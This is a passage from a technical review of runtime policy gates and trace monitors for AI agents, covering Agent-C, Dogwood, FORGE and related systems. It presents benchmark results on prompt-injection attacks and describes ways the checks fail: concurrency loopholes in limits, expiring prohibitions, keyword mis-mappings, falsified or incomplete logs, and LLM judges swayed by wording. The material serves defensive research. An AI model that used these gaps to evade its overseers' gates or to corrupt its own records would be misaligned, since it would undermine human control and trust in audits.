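for each new event:
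    if the event is a user message:
        append it to the trace
    if the event is a request for tool call c:
        if the trace followed by c satisfies every rule:
            append c to the trace
            run c and append its result to the trace
        otherwise:
            refuse c
```

The gate can check each call without rereading the whole trace. For rules without variables, it only needs the two bits per subformula in Havelund and Roşu's algorithm. Rules with variables or totals need sets and sums. In the shop example, the gate stores one bit for the authentication rule, a set of order numbers for the confirmation rule and a running total for the $500 limit on refunds per session.

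| Event | Decision | `auth` | Confirmed orders | Refund total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request for `get_order(7)` | refuse | false | none | $0 |
| request for `find_user`, which returns an account | run | true | none | $0 |
| request for `get_order(7)` | run | true | none | $0 |
| customer agrees to the refund of order 7 | record | true | 7 | $0 |
| request for `refund(8, $450)` | refuse | true | 7 | $0 |
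| request for `refund(7, $120)` | run | true | 7 | $120 |

The gate has to discard any changes to this stored state when it refuses a call. If it had kept the $450 from the refused refund, the last request would have brought the total to $570, and the gate would have wrongly refused that one too.

### Why the trace stays compliant

Suppose every rule has the form "always (call → condition)", where the condition concerns the call's arguments and the events before it. We can then show by induction that the trace satisfies every rule at all times:

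1. The empty trace contains no calls, so it satisfies every rule.
2. Suppose the trace satisfies every rule and the gate appends one more event. The earlier steps still comply, because their conditions do not depend on anything later. If the new event is a user message or a result, it is not a call, so the rules require nothing of it. If it is a call, the gate appended it only after checking that it satisfies the rules.

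A refused call never enters the trace. This proof, like the one for the gate with one stored bit, requires no assumption about the language model.

It depends on three premises. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls the first two complete mediation and faithful observation.

Complete mediation means that every relevant call is checked before it runs. The FORGE system intercepts the functions that agent frameworks use to run tools, as well as common libraries for web requests, but it does not intercept raw network connections that a tool's code opens.

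Faithful observation means that the trace is accurate. If the trace records a successful lookup that never happened, the gate will let the agent read the order.

The third premise is that the formal rule expresses what the operator meant. This premise is needed because a gate enforces a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one.

### Agent-C's rule language

Kamath and colleagues built a gate called Agent-C. Its rules use five templates, which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not":

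- `Forall` requires every call to a tool to meet a condition.
- `Exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition.
- `Before` requires an earlier call to another tool.
- `After` requires a later call to another tool.
- `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order.

With the shop's tool names, their authentication rule is roughly:

```
Before( get_order(order = o),  True,
        find_user(email = e),  output ≠ "user not found" and output = owner(o) )
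```

The first line selects the calls the rule covers, here every call to `get_order`. The second line describes the call that must come before each of them, a successful lookup of the account that owns the order.

The trace may not show who owns the order, because the agent may not have read the order yet. `owner(o)` is therefore a state query, which is a read-only function. The tool's developer provides it, and Agent-C runs it when the model proposes a call. Another state query compares the payment method in a refund request with the one in the shop's records. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

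State queries let a rule use facts that no tool has returned to the agent. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data. If someone edits an order between the query and the refund, the gate's decision is based on an outdated value.

### Asking a solver whether the run can still comply

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic and passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. If Z3 finds a finite continuation of the trace that includes the proposed call and satisfies all the rules, Agent-C accepts the call. Otherwise it discards the call, including when the search exceeds the two-minute limit.

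For the authentication rule, this test gives the same answer as the simple gate, because no later call can fix one that came too early. The two can differ on rules that use `After`. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file, because it can still close the file later. When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C uses Z3 to check whether the trace can end there. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error status. The guarantee that a finished run satisfies every rule therefore covers only runs that end normally.

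Searching for a continuation can also catch a call that would make a later violation unavoidable. The shop in the earlier example requires an email after every refund but forbids emails after the agent has read an order. If an agent reads an order and then requests a refund, a gate that checked only the ban on emails would allow the refund, and the agent could not send the required email without breaking the ban. Agent-C would refuse the refund, because no continuation satisfies both rules.

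But the solver can choose the results of future calls, and real tools may return something else. Suppose that

- every refund must be followed by an email,
- an email requires an earlier successful address lookup, and
- the agent may look up an address only once.

Agent-C allows a refund at the start of the run because the lookup could still succeed. If the lookup then fails, no continuation of the run satisfies all three rules, and the shop has already paid the refund.

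This example also shows a gap in one step of the published proof. Kamath and colleagues argue that adding a result to the trace cannot break compliance, because no rule may refer to the result of the current call. That is true for rules about the past, but here the failed lookup makes a later obligation impossible to meet. Their conclusion about runs that end normally still holds, because Agent-C uses the solver to check again before it ends a run.

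### Resampling a refused call

When Agent-C rejects a call, it has the model generate another. How much the model must regenerate depends on whether Agent-C can access the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can have the model generate the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C discards only that argument. Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs the state queries and the solver. If the solver finds no compliant continuation, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. The model does not have to process the prompt again.

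Companies that host closed models do not provide all these probabilities, so for these models Agent-C discards the whole call and resends the full prompt. With either kind of model, it stops after a fixed number of attempts and adds an error message to the context.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the open model Qwen3-8B. The model completed 42.1% of the retail tasks when it could go back within a call, and 36.5% when it had to start again. Going back also used 40% fewer output tokens. On airline tasks, the success rates were 39.3% and 36.7%, respectively. Both methods kept every run compliant because the solver approves each call before it runs.

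### Agent-C on τ-bench

The main tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. The researchers wrote the policies in Agent-C's language and added a tool that records the customer's approval in the trace.

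The two main measures are conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the policy, and utility, the share in which it also completed the task. The table gives percentages for two closed models from 2025, first without Agent-C and then with it.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, conformance | 93.0 → 100 | 91.9 → 100 |
| Retail, utility | 76.5 → 80.5 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
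| Airline, conformance | 70.0 → 100 | 71.3 → 100 |
| Airline, utility | 42.0 → 43.5 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Adversarial retail, conformance | 23.5 → 100 | 70.6 → 100 |
| Adversarial airline, conformance | 47.1 → 100 | 78.4 → 100 |

Across all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figures depend heavily on the adversarial tasks, which make up 17% of the total but account for about 22 of the 45 tasks in which Claude broke the policy.

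Kamath and colleagues report different overall utility figures in two versions of the paper. In the longer version's abstract, utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In the later conference abstract, it rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The conference figures match the averages of the results in the table, and they mean that each model completed about five more of the 165 ordinary tasks.

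Perfect conformance is expected from the proof, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation works. Kamath and colleagues also report that Agent-C reduced harm to zero, but they count a run as harmful only if it breaks the policy, so this follows from the conformance result. The utility result is more informative. A gate could achieve perfect conformance by refusing every tool call, but agents completed slightly more tasks with Agent-C than before.

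The gains were larger for weaker models. The comparison on open models included two other guardrails, DynaGuard and the rule-based monitor from *AgentSpec* (2025). These are the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
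| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C, but it let the agent break the policy in about a fifth of them. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's results also depend on how well they translated the policy. Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

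### Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for agents, in August 2026. It extends Cedar, an AWS language for specifying who may do what. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so earlier events don't affect the decision. Dogwood adds conditions on earlier events.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only after an approval. In simplified form:

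```
permit SellShares
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h ApproveSale::response {
        same stock, same number of shares, approved: true
    }
}
```

The gate keeps a history of requests, successful responses and errors. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood defines its common patterns using a small core of metric first-order temporal logic. In Dogwood, `formerly within` and `since within` are the operators *once* and *since* with a time window added. Policies can use `count` to limit the number of calls and `sum` to limit the total amount.

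Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the temporal condition first and passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact about the request. As usual, Cedar then allows the call only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

The hosted version limits each policy to three temporal operators and each gate to 25 temporal policies. This would be enough for the gates that Yu and colleagues compiled, which had 10 and 5 rules, if no rule needed more than three operators.

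Each condition also needs a time window of at most 24 hours. For permissions, this is inconvenient but safe, because the agent has to obtain a new approval when the old one expires. But prohibitions expire too. If a rule forbids outside emails after the agent has read an order, the agent can still send one if the session lasts more than a day after that read.

The history covers only one session, which the caller identifies with an ID. When the operator adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions so that the gate does not apply new rules to an old history. The agent must then start a new session with an empty history. The shop's customer would have to authenticate again, but a limit on total refunds would also restart from zero.

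### Losing Cedar's policy analysis

Tools for Cedar use automated reasoning to prove facts about a set of policies for all possible requests, not just a few test cases. AWS gave this as one reason to use Cedar with agents, since the approach works at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. These tools do not support temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS therefore created a separate language to keep Cedar fully analysable.

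The operator therefore loses an automatic check when rules become harder to get right. For example, one Dogwood rule might permit `get_order` only after `find_user`, while another permits `find_user` only after `get_order`. Each rule looks reasonable assuming the other tool is always available, but together they block both tools forever.

AWS offers a log-only mode, which records a policy's decisions without enforcing them. This would reveal the deadlock as soon as an agent tried either tool, but it would miss a rule that fails only in situations the logged sessions never reached.

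### Concurrent calls

The induction relied on events arriving one at a time, but agents can request several calls at once. AWS gives the example of three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 each, which together exceed a $5,000 limit.

Suppose the rule adds the current amount to the total of all completed transfers, which it finds by counting responses. This works if the agent waits for each transfer to finish. But when the three requests arrive together, none of the transfers has produced a response yet, so the total leaves them out. A rule that counts requests includes the transfers still in progress.

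| Event | Total if the rule counts responses | Total if the rule counts requests |
|---|---|---|
| first request | $0 + $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow |
| second request | $0 + $2,000, allow | $4,000, allow |
| third request | $0 + $2,000, allow | $6,000, refuse |
| money that leaves the account | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The single-use approval for bank transfers has the same weakness. It is generally safer to wait until an event succeeds before counting it as granting permission, but to count an event that uses up permission as soon as the agent requests it. An authentication rule that requires a successful response is therefore safe under concurrency. If the model requests `find_user` and `get_order` together, the gate refuses `get_order` because `find_user` has not succeeded yet.

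To keep failed transfers from using up the limit, the gate can reserve the amount when it allows a request and release it if the tool reports that no money moved. If a transfer times out and its outcome is unknown, the amount should stay reserved.

The gate must also check and record each request in a single step. Otherwise, two copies of the gate could both read a total of $4,000, each approve another $1,000, and only then record their decisions. The account would then pay out $6,000 in total, even though the rule counts requests.

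FORGE faces a similar delay between recording an event and using it in a decision. It numbers the updates to its history and postpones each decision until it has processed every recorded event that could have influenced the call. Palumbo and colleagues note that this can fail if a function starts several tasks internally and FORGE does not intercept those tasks' messages. Agent-C's formal model allows only one call in progress at a time, so its proof does not cover parallel calls.

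### What history a rule can use

The systems differ in how much of the past their rules can refer to. In *AgentSpec*, a rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to test, and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment, the rule may test whether the amount exceeds a threshold and then ask the user to confirm. The response can also make the model re-examine its decision. This form suits rules about a single step, but the conditions in a rule about the order of steps have to look up the earlier ones. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec did not reliably make agents authenticate customers before taking other actions.

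Agent-C and Dogwood keep a history of calls and results. This is enough for most rules in the catalogue, but the order of events does not show which earlier events influenced a call. Suppose one agent reads emails from strangers while another answers customers. A stranger's email may appear in the log just before a message to a customer, even though the two agents never exchanged information.

FORGE, which an earlier version of the paper presented as a policy compiler, records a graph instead. Each message, call and result is a node, and an edge from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Rules query this graph in Datalog, a logic language for databases. The following example from Palumbo and colleagues blocks an outgoing message if it depends on both untrusted input and secret data:

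```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The second line is recursive, so it follows chains of influence of any length, such as one from an email through a summary and a second agent to the final message. Similar rules define `HasSecret`.

The graph adds less when a single agent does all the work. Like basic label tracking, FORGE assumes that a model's reply depends on every message in the model's context. In the basic agent loop, everything the agent has read therefore counts as an influence on its next call, much as it would in an ordinary log. The graph is more selective when several agents have separate contexts. Unnecessary edges can only make a rule like this one stricter, but the rule can miss a leak if an edge is missing.

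| System | What a rule can refer to |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The current event, and whatever its conditions look up |
| Dogwood | Earlier calls and results in the session, for up to 24 hours |
| Agent-C | All earlier calls and results in the run, and current data from the tools |
| FORGE | Messages, calls and results that may have influenced the call, across agents |

None of these covers everything. Datalog has no built-in support for time, so a FORGE rule with a ten-minute window has to compare timestamps explicitly. Dogwood has time windows but cannot track influence from one agent to another.

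Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a drug-safety system in which several agents consult a US Food and Drug Administration database. An agent had to obtain a supervisor's approval in its current session, and approval given to another agent did not count. Agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. All 15 answers with FORGE were still correct. Average time per trial rose from 59 to 67 seconds, partly because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

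On the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. Gemini's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

The policy can matter more than the gate. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to run two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One followed the information-flow rules of FIDES, which block important calls once the agent has read untrusted text. The other checked whether the user had asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Under both policies, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

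| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Checks on request and source | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The second policy let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks as the FIDES rules did, with nearly the same protection. It still stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could complete without either policy.

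With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond, including communication with the gate. FORGE evaluates its rules on a finite set of recorded facts and, unlike Agent-C, does not search for possible continuations.

### Gates compared with plan checks

A gate uses the actual results of earlier calls, whereas a plan checker has to allow for different possible results. For example, a plan checker must explore both a successful and a failed `find_user` call, but a gate waits for the result and stores it. Because the gate checks only the path the agent takes, it raises no false alarms about paths that could never occur. The agent can also change its plan after every result without needing a new proof.

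However, a gate refuses a call only when the agent requests it, after earlier calls have taken effect. Suppose the shop allows only one change to each order, and a customer wants to swap a camera for a cheaper model and add a case. The agent swaps the camera first, which the gate allows because the call breaks no rule. The gate then refuses the second change, so the customer cannot have the case. If the agent had first written a plan with two separate changes, a checker would have found the violation before either took effect, and the agent could have combined the changes into one call.

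Agent-C's search for a continuation does not help here, because after the first change the run can still satisfy every rule if the agent stops. The solver would find the dead end only if the rules also required the agent to add the case, but that requirement comes from the customer's request, not the shop's policy.

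## What the trace must record and whether it can be trusted

A gate or monitor can be no more accurate than the trace it reads. Software has to record each call and result, then label each one with the terms from the rules that apply to it. A mistake in either step can change the verdict, even if the formula is right and the monitor has no bugs.

### From raw calls to propositions

Like Xiao and colleagues, Fu and colleagues evaluate each basic test in ordinary code and pass on only the true-or-false answers, in this case to the model checker nuXmv. In their example, an agent calls `read` on `README.md`, and the tool returns text containing "hello".

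| Test | At the call | At the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `read` | true | false |
| The path is `README.md` | true | false |
| `read` returns | false | true |
| The returned text contains "hello" | false | true |

The rule "whenever `read` returns, the text contains 'hello'" becomes a formula about the bottom two rows. nuXmv never receives the file's contents, so it cannot detect an error in one of the tests.

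These tests name a particular tool. A rule for many different agents needs broader categories, such as "destructive action", and software has to assign each tool to one. Kekatos and colleagues do this with keywords. A tool counts as destructive if its name contains a word like `delete` or `purge`, and as an approval if its name contains a word like `confirm` or `consent`. In one recorded run, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The mapping drops the first two calls and reduces the others to an approval followed by a destructive action, which satisfies the rule that approval must come first.

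This mapping counts the call to `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval regardless of what the tool returned. It also drops the arguments, so one approval covers every later risky action in the run.

Keywords can also match by accident. The original list contained `ack`, meant for acknowledgements, which also appears in "slack". The mapping therefore treated 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from flagging anything for the rest of its run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the list, without changing the formulas, the rules flagged 63.9% of the successful attacks in the Slack tasks, up from 40.3%.

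They could make this correction because they still had the original runs. The software in *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) adds standard labels to each event, such as the class of action and the sensitivity of the data. It also keeps references to the raw record so that an operator who finds a wrong label can correct it and check old runs again.

### One tool name, many actions

A tool's name identifies the action taken if the tool does one thing. A shell, which runs any command the model writes, can delete a file, upload a document or install a program, and the trace lists all three as calls to the same tool. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) contrasts the shell with a fixed catalogue of tools, which exposes only functions the operator has authorised.

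The text of a shell command only partly shows what the command will do. For example, `python audit.py` does not show what the script does, and Kim and colleagues point out that a single shell call may perform many file and network operations. Their shell, Flowsh, therefore observes a command's effects by recording which files it opens and routing its network traffic through a proxy. It also holds file changes in a temporary layer until they pass the policy check or the user approves them. Network requests need to be checked before they are sent because they cannot be undone.

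Fu and colleagues measured how much a log of calls can miss. They ran 800 attack tasks and evaluated the same runs with three versions of the record.

| What the record contains | Attacks found to have succeeded | Where the attack hid code inside a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, and the environment throughout the run | 93.8% | 100% |
| Calls, and the environment at the end | 73.9% | 96.5% |
| Calls only | 47.0% | 0% |

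An operator who saw only the tool calls would conclude that about half of the attacks had failed and that hidden code in tools was harmless. Observing the environment also has a limit. The software records only the facts that the specifications mention, so it would miss a harmful effect that nobody had thought to specify.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much a temporal monitor can detect in existing records. They took runs published with three benchmarks, mapped the calls to events and replayed them offline through MonPoly, the monitor for rules with variables and time windows. Because no agent or language model was running, the results show whether a rule would have raised an alarm on a past run, but not how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

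They wrote five generic rules, all of the form `always (risky(a) → once approved(a))`. Each covers one type of risky action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking
- turning off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out, such as by email or upload
- changing a setting or controlling a device.

The detailed AgentDojo results come from runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. STAC is a collection of attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one.

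| Records | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The first two results are weaker than they look. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so `once approved(a)` is always false and each rule reduces to "never take this type of action". A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts without temporal logic.

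The alarm rate therefore depends on the agent's task. In banking tasks, where customers often ask for payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel tasks, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. The alarm rate also depends on the mapping. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the keyword categories with hand-made labels for 54 tools, detection on AgentDojo rose to 79.9%, but alarms on harmless runs rose to 43.9%.

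A false alarm rate of 29.3% is too high for a gate. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the generic rules to select runs for human review. STAC contains only attacks, so the 71.8% has no corresponding false alarm rate.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, which might have left time to intervene. However, the rules flag any risky action, so actions in the user's own task may have triggered some of these early alarms.

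### A rule about the payee

Some of the banking records contain enough history for a more selective rule. After reading the inbox and looking up past transactions, the agent might pay a supplier whose account number appears in those transactions, or it might pay an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The rule could distinguish these two runs by what the agent read before the payment.

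The payee rule uses this history:

`for every payee p, always (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))`

A payee is known if an earlier record listed them as the sender or recipient of a payment. Compared with the generic rule about moving money, the payee rule reduced detection of successful banking attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%, and alarms on harmless runs from 44.0% to 24.0%. (The earlier banking figures are higher because they combine all five rules.)

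There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the second change is a drop from 11 alarms to 6. Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 harmless runs from many models, where the payee rule removed 75 alarms, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. The rule could not have added any alarms, because without recorded approvals the generic rule already flags every transfer.

The benefit is smaller when the other rules are also active, since a harmless run may trigger one of them instead. With the payee rule and a similar rule for email recipients, the false alarm rate across all four AgentDojo domains fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed.

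### Trusting only the answers to lookups

The payee rule relies on the recorded history, and an attacker may be able to plant text that makes this history misleading. Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule by changing when a payee counts as known:

`known_payee(p)` holds if the agent called a lookup tool and the next event was that tool's result, which contained p.

The repaired rule no longer treats a payee as known because of text that no lookup returned, whatever the text's format. None of the planted text in the study's tests defeated it. The repair did not change the number of attacks detected (403 of 576) or the number of false alarms (6 in 25 harmless runs). Without planted text, the two versions of the rule gave the same results, so only a test in which an attacker plants text can show which is safer.

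The repair does not help if an attacker can forge a lookup in the trace or control the tool that returns its result. The trace must also include an identifier that links each result to its call, because when an agent makes several calls at once, the next event may be the result of a different call.

Even a genuine lookup shows only that the payee appears in the account's records. The customer may not want to pay that person now, as in the attacks that got past Yu and colleagues' banking gate. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions: the payee must have been known before the session began, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must be explicitly confirmed. They could not test them because the benchmarks do not record the necessary data.

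### Harm in the meaning of text

The five rules barely distinguished safe from unsafe records in R-Judge, flagging 16.3% of the safe records and 23.6% of the unsafe ones. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this to harm that depends on the meaning of a text, such as misinformation or unsafe advice. If an agent emails someone dangerous medical advice, the trace contains an ordinary call to `send_email`.

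They treat 23.6% as the most that any rule about a trace's structure can achieve. That seems too strong, because Xiao and colleagues' rules flagged 87% with the help of the benchmark's list of risk types. The limit for rules written without that list probably lies between the two figures.

A language model can judge meaning, but its verdict may depend on irrelevant wording. Fu and colleagues changed the text of recorded runs in four ways, such as adding a claim that the agent had worked securely, but kept the agent's actions and their effects the same. A judge based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed its security verdict at least once for 25.4% of the runs. An operator can still record a judge's verdict as an event and require approval before an email is sent. The monitor can then guarantee that the judge approved the email, but not that the email is harmless.

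### Why the approvals are missing

Kekatos and colleagues searched the STAC benchmark for approvals that came before the harmful step, and τ-bench for approvals that came before a change to the data.

| Benchmark | User messages per run | Runs with an approval before the action |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% |

In AgentDojo, the user states a task and then writes nothing more, so the runs cannot contain a user's approval of something the agent proposed. STAC allows the user to reply, but its attacks work by reaching the harmful step without asking the user again. A strict search found words of permission in 8.1% of the STAC chains, almost always too late.

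τ-bench's policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, and its simulated customers can answer. Of its 1,980 recorded runs, 1,039 contained an approval before the change. About 59% of the runs in which the agent changed data therefore had an approval that the search could recognise. In the others, the agent may have skipped the question, or the customer may have agreed in words that the search missed. The figure also does not show whether each yes was for the right order.

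Rules that require approval could therefore distinguish between runs in τ-bench, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks for measuring detection. Kekatos and colleagues recommend a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

Deployed software can already record approvals. Anthropic's documentation describes an event that logs each decision to grant or refuse a tool permission, with the time, a sequence number and the tool's name. The event also records whether the decision came from a user or a configuration setting, which is necessary for checking a rule that requires a person's consent.

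A recorded approval may reflect little thought. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve roughly 93% of its permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate, according to figures that Kim and colleagues cite. Enforcing the rule "no refund without approval" therefore guarantees that someone agreed to the refund, but not that they read the request.

### Twelve fields for each event

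Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. The examples below apply them to the shop.

| Field | What a rule can check with it |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | The customer confirmed within the last ten minutes |
| `actor` | The yes came from the customer, not the agent |
| `tool` | The agent called `find_user` before `get_order` |
| `action` | Every kind of deletion needs approval, whatever the tool's name |
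| `object` | The confirmation and the refund concern the same order |
| `recipient` | The money goes to the person the customer named |
| `source` | The account number came from a lookup |
| `approval_id` | Each approval covers one particular refund and is used once |
| `session_id` | Refunds in this session total at most $500 |
| `state_before` | The order had not already been refunded |
| `state_after` | The refund changed only the intended order |
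| `trust_domain` | No value from an outsider's message determined the payee |

The `source` field records where a value came from, which ordinary logs leave out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, notes that greater detail takes more storage and exposes more private data.

The three attack benchmarks record which tools were called, and some of their runs identify a recipient or object. None has real timestamps, approval identifiers or the state before and after each call, so Kekatos and colleagues had to test rules with time windows on logs they wrote themselves. One rule allowed a data export within 24 hours of consent, and MonPoly accepted an export after 12 hours and flagged the same export after 48. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces in a generated test set. These tests show that the monitor handles time correctly, but they don't measure how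 often real agents break such rules.

The twelve fields do not include the gate's own decision. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a record that separates the call the model requested from the command that ran. The record also stores each guardrail's verdict and the version of the policy in force. An auditor can then tell whether the model never requested a missing refund or the gate refused it, and which rules applied at the time.

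### Who writes the record

The software that runs the agent usually also writes the trace. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that software.

A common safeguard is a hash chain, a series of linked checksums that reveals later changes to a record. Dai and colleagues added one to a coding agent's software and made the software write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check every time, because nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them.

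Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for one call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. These gaps hide what the model attempted, but not violations of rules about completed actions, because the refused calls never ran.

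Other errors would change a verdict. In the shop, omitting a successful `find_user` result from the trace makes a proper order lookup look like a violation, while omitting `get_order` hides a real violation.

Careful reading does not reliably catch altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a majority of human readers flagged 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% and 5%, respectively.

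A second record, written by a separate process that the agent's software could not control, worked better. This process logged all messages to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. Ordinary code then checked the two records against each other for omissions and additions. On runs with GPT-5.5, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

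The second record has gaps too. It stores whether a program reported success or failure, but not everything the program printed. A false version of the run's last tool result can therefore go undetected, because the software never sends that result back to the model. The method also assumes that the second record's operator is honest, unless the model's provider keeps its own copy of the messages. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched. For a refund on a remote server, the operator would also need the payment system's records, since a local log of programs and files cannot show whether the money moved.

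## What happens to the task after a call is refused

A gate can guarantee that the agent never refunds an order without the customer's confirmation, but the customer may still be entitled to the refund. After the gate refuses the call, the agent may ask for confirmation, look for another way to move the money, or give up.

### Safe and unsafe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, sort runs by two questions: whether the agent completed the task, and whether it broke a rule. A completed task without a violation is a safe success, and a completed task with a violation is an unsafe success. Everything else is a failure. The main measure is

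`safe success rate = tasks completed without a violation / all tasks`

The ordinary success rate counts unsafe successes too. Suppose the shop gives an agent ten refund tasks. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | No gate | Gate, and the agent gives up when refused | Gate, and the agent asks the customer when refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Unsafe success | 5 | 0 | 0 |
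| Failure | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Without a gate, the agent refunds five orders that the customer never confirmed. The gate prevents all five violations. If the agent gives up after a refusal, the safe success rate stays at 30%, while the ordinary success rate falls from 80% to 30%. If the agent asks for the missing confirmation instead, it completes three of the five tasks properly and runs out of turns in the other two.

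If the model makes the same choices, a gate that refuses only violating calls cannot turn a safe success into a failure, because a compliant run contains no calls to refuse. The safe success rate can fall only if the gate also refuses compliant calls, or if the checking itself changes what the model does. It rises only if the agent completes tasks after a refusal. Kamath and colleagues' utility measure is also a safe success rate, and it rose slightly when they added Agent-C.

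### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, using three architectures. In Tool-Calling, the software runs every call the model requests. In Triad, the same model also writes a plan before each step and reviews each proposed call as a verifier. Triad-Safety adds the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. They ran every task three times with each model and architecture, for a total of 2,970 episodes. Each cell in the table below shows the percentage of episodes that were safe successes, followed by the percentage that were successes, safe or not.

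| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 / 22.7 | 0.7 / 25.3 | 0.0 / 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 20.0 | 0.6 / 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 / 28.7 | 5.3 / 26.0 | 4.7 / 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 / 4.9 | 4.4 / 5.5 | 2.9 / 5.5 |

The safe success rate was below 5% in all but one setting. The two architectures with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. Some of the extra tokens come from the planning step, which Tool-Calling does not have.

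Dantas and colleagues use the same name for a different claim, that enforcement reduces safe success, which they give their lowest certainty rating. The table does not support this claim, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and no setting with a verifier had a lower rate than Tool-Calling.

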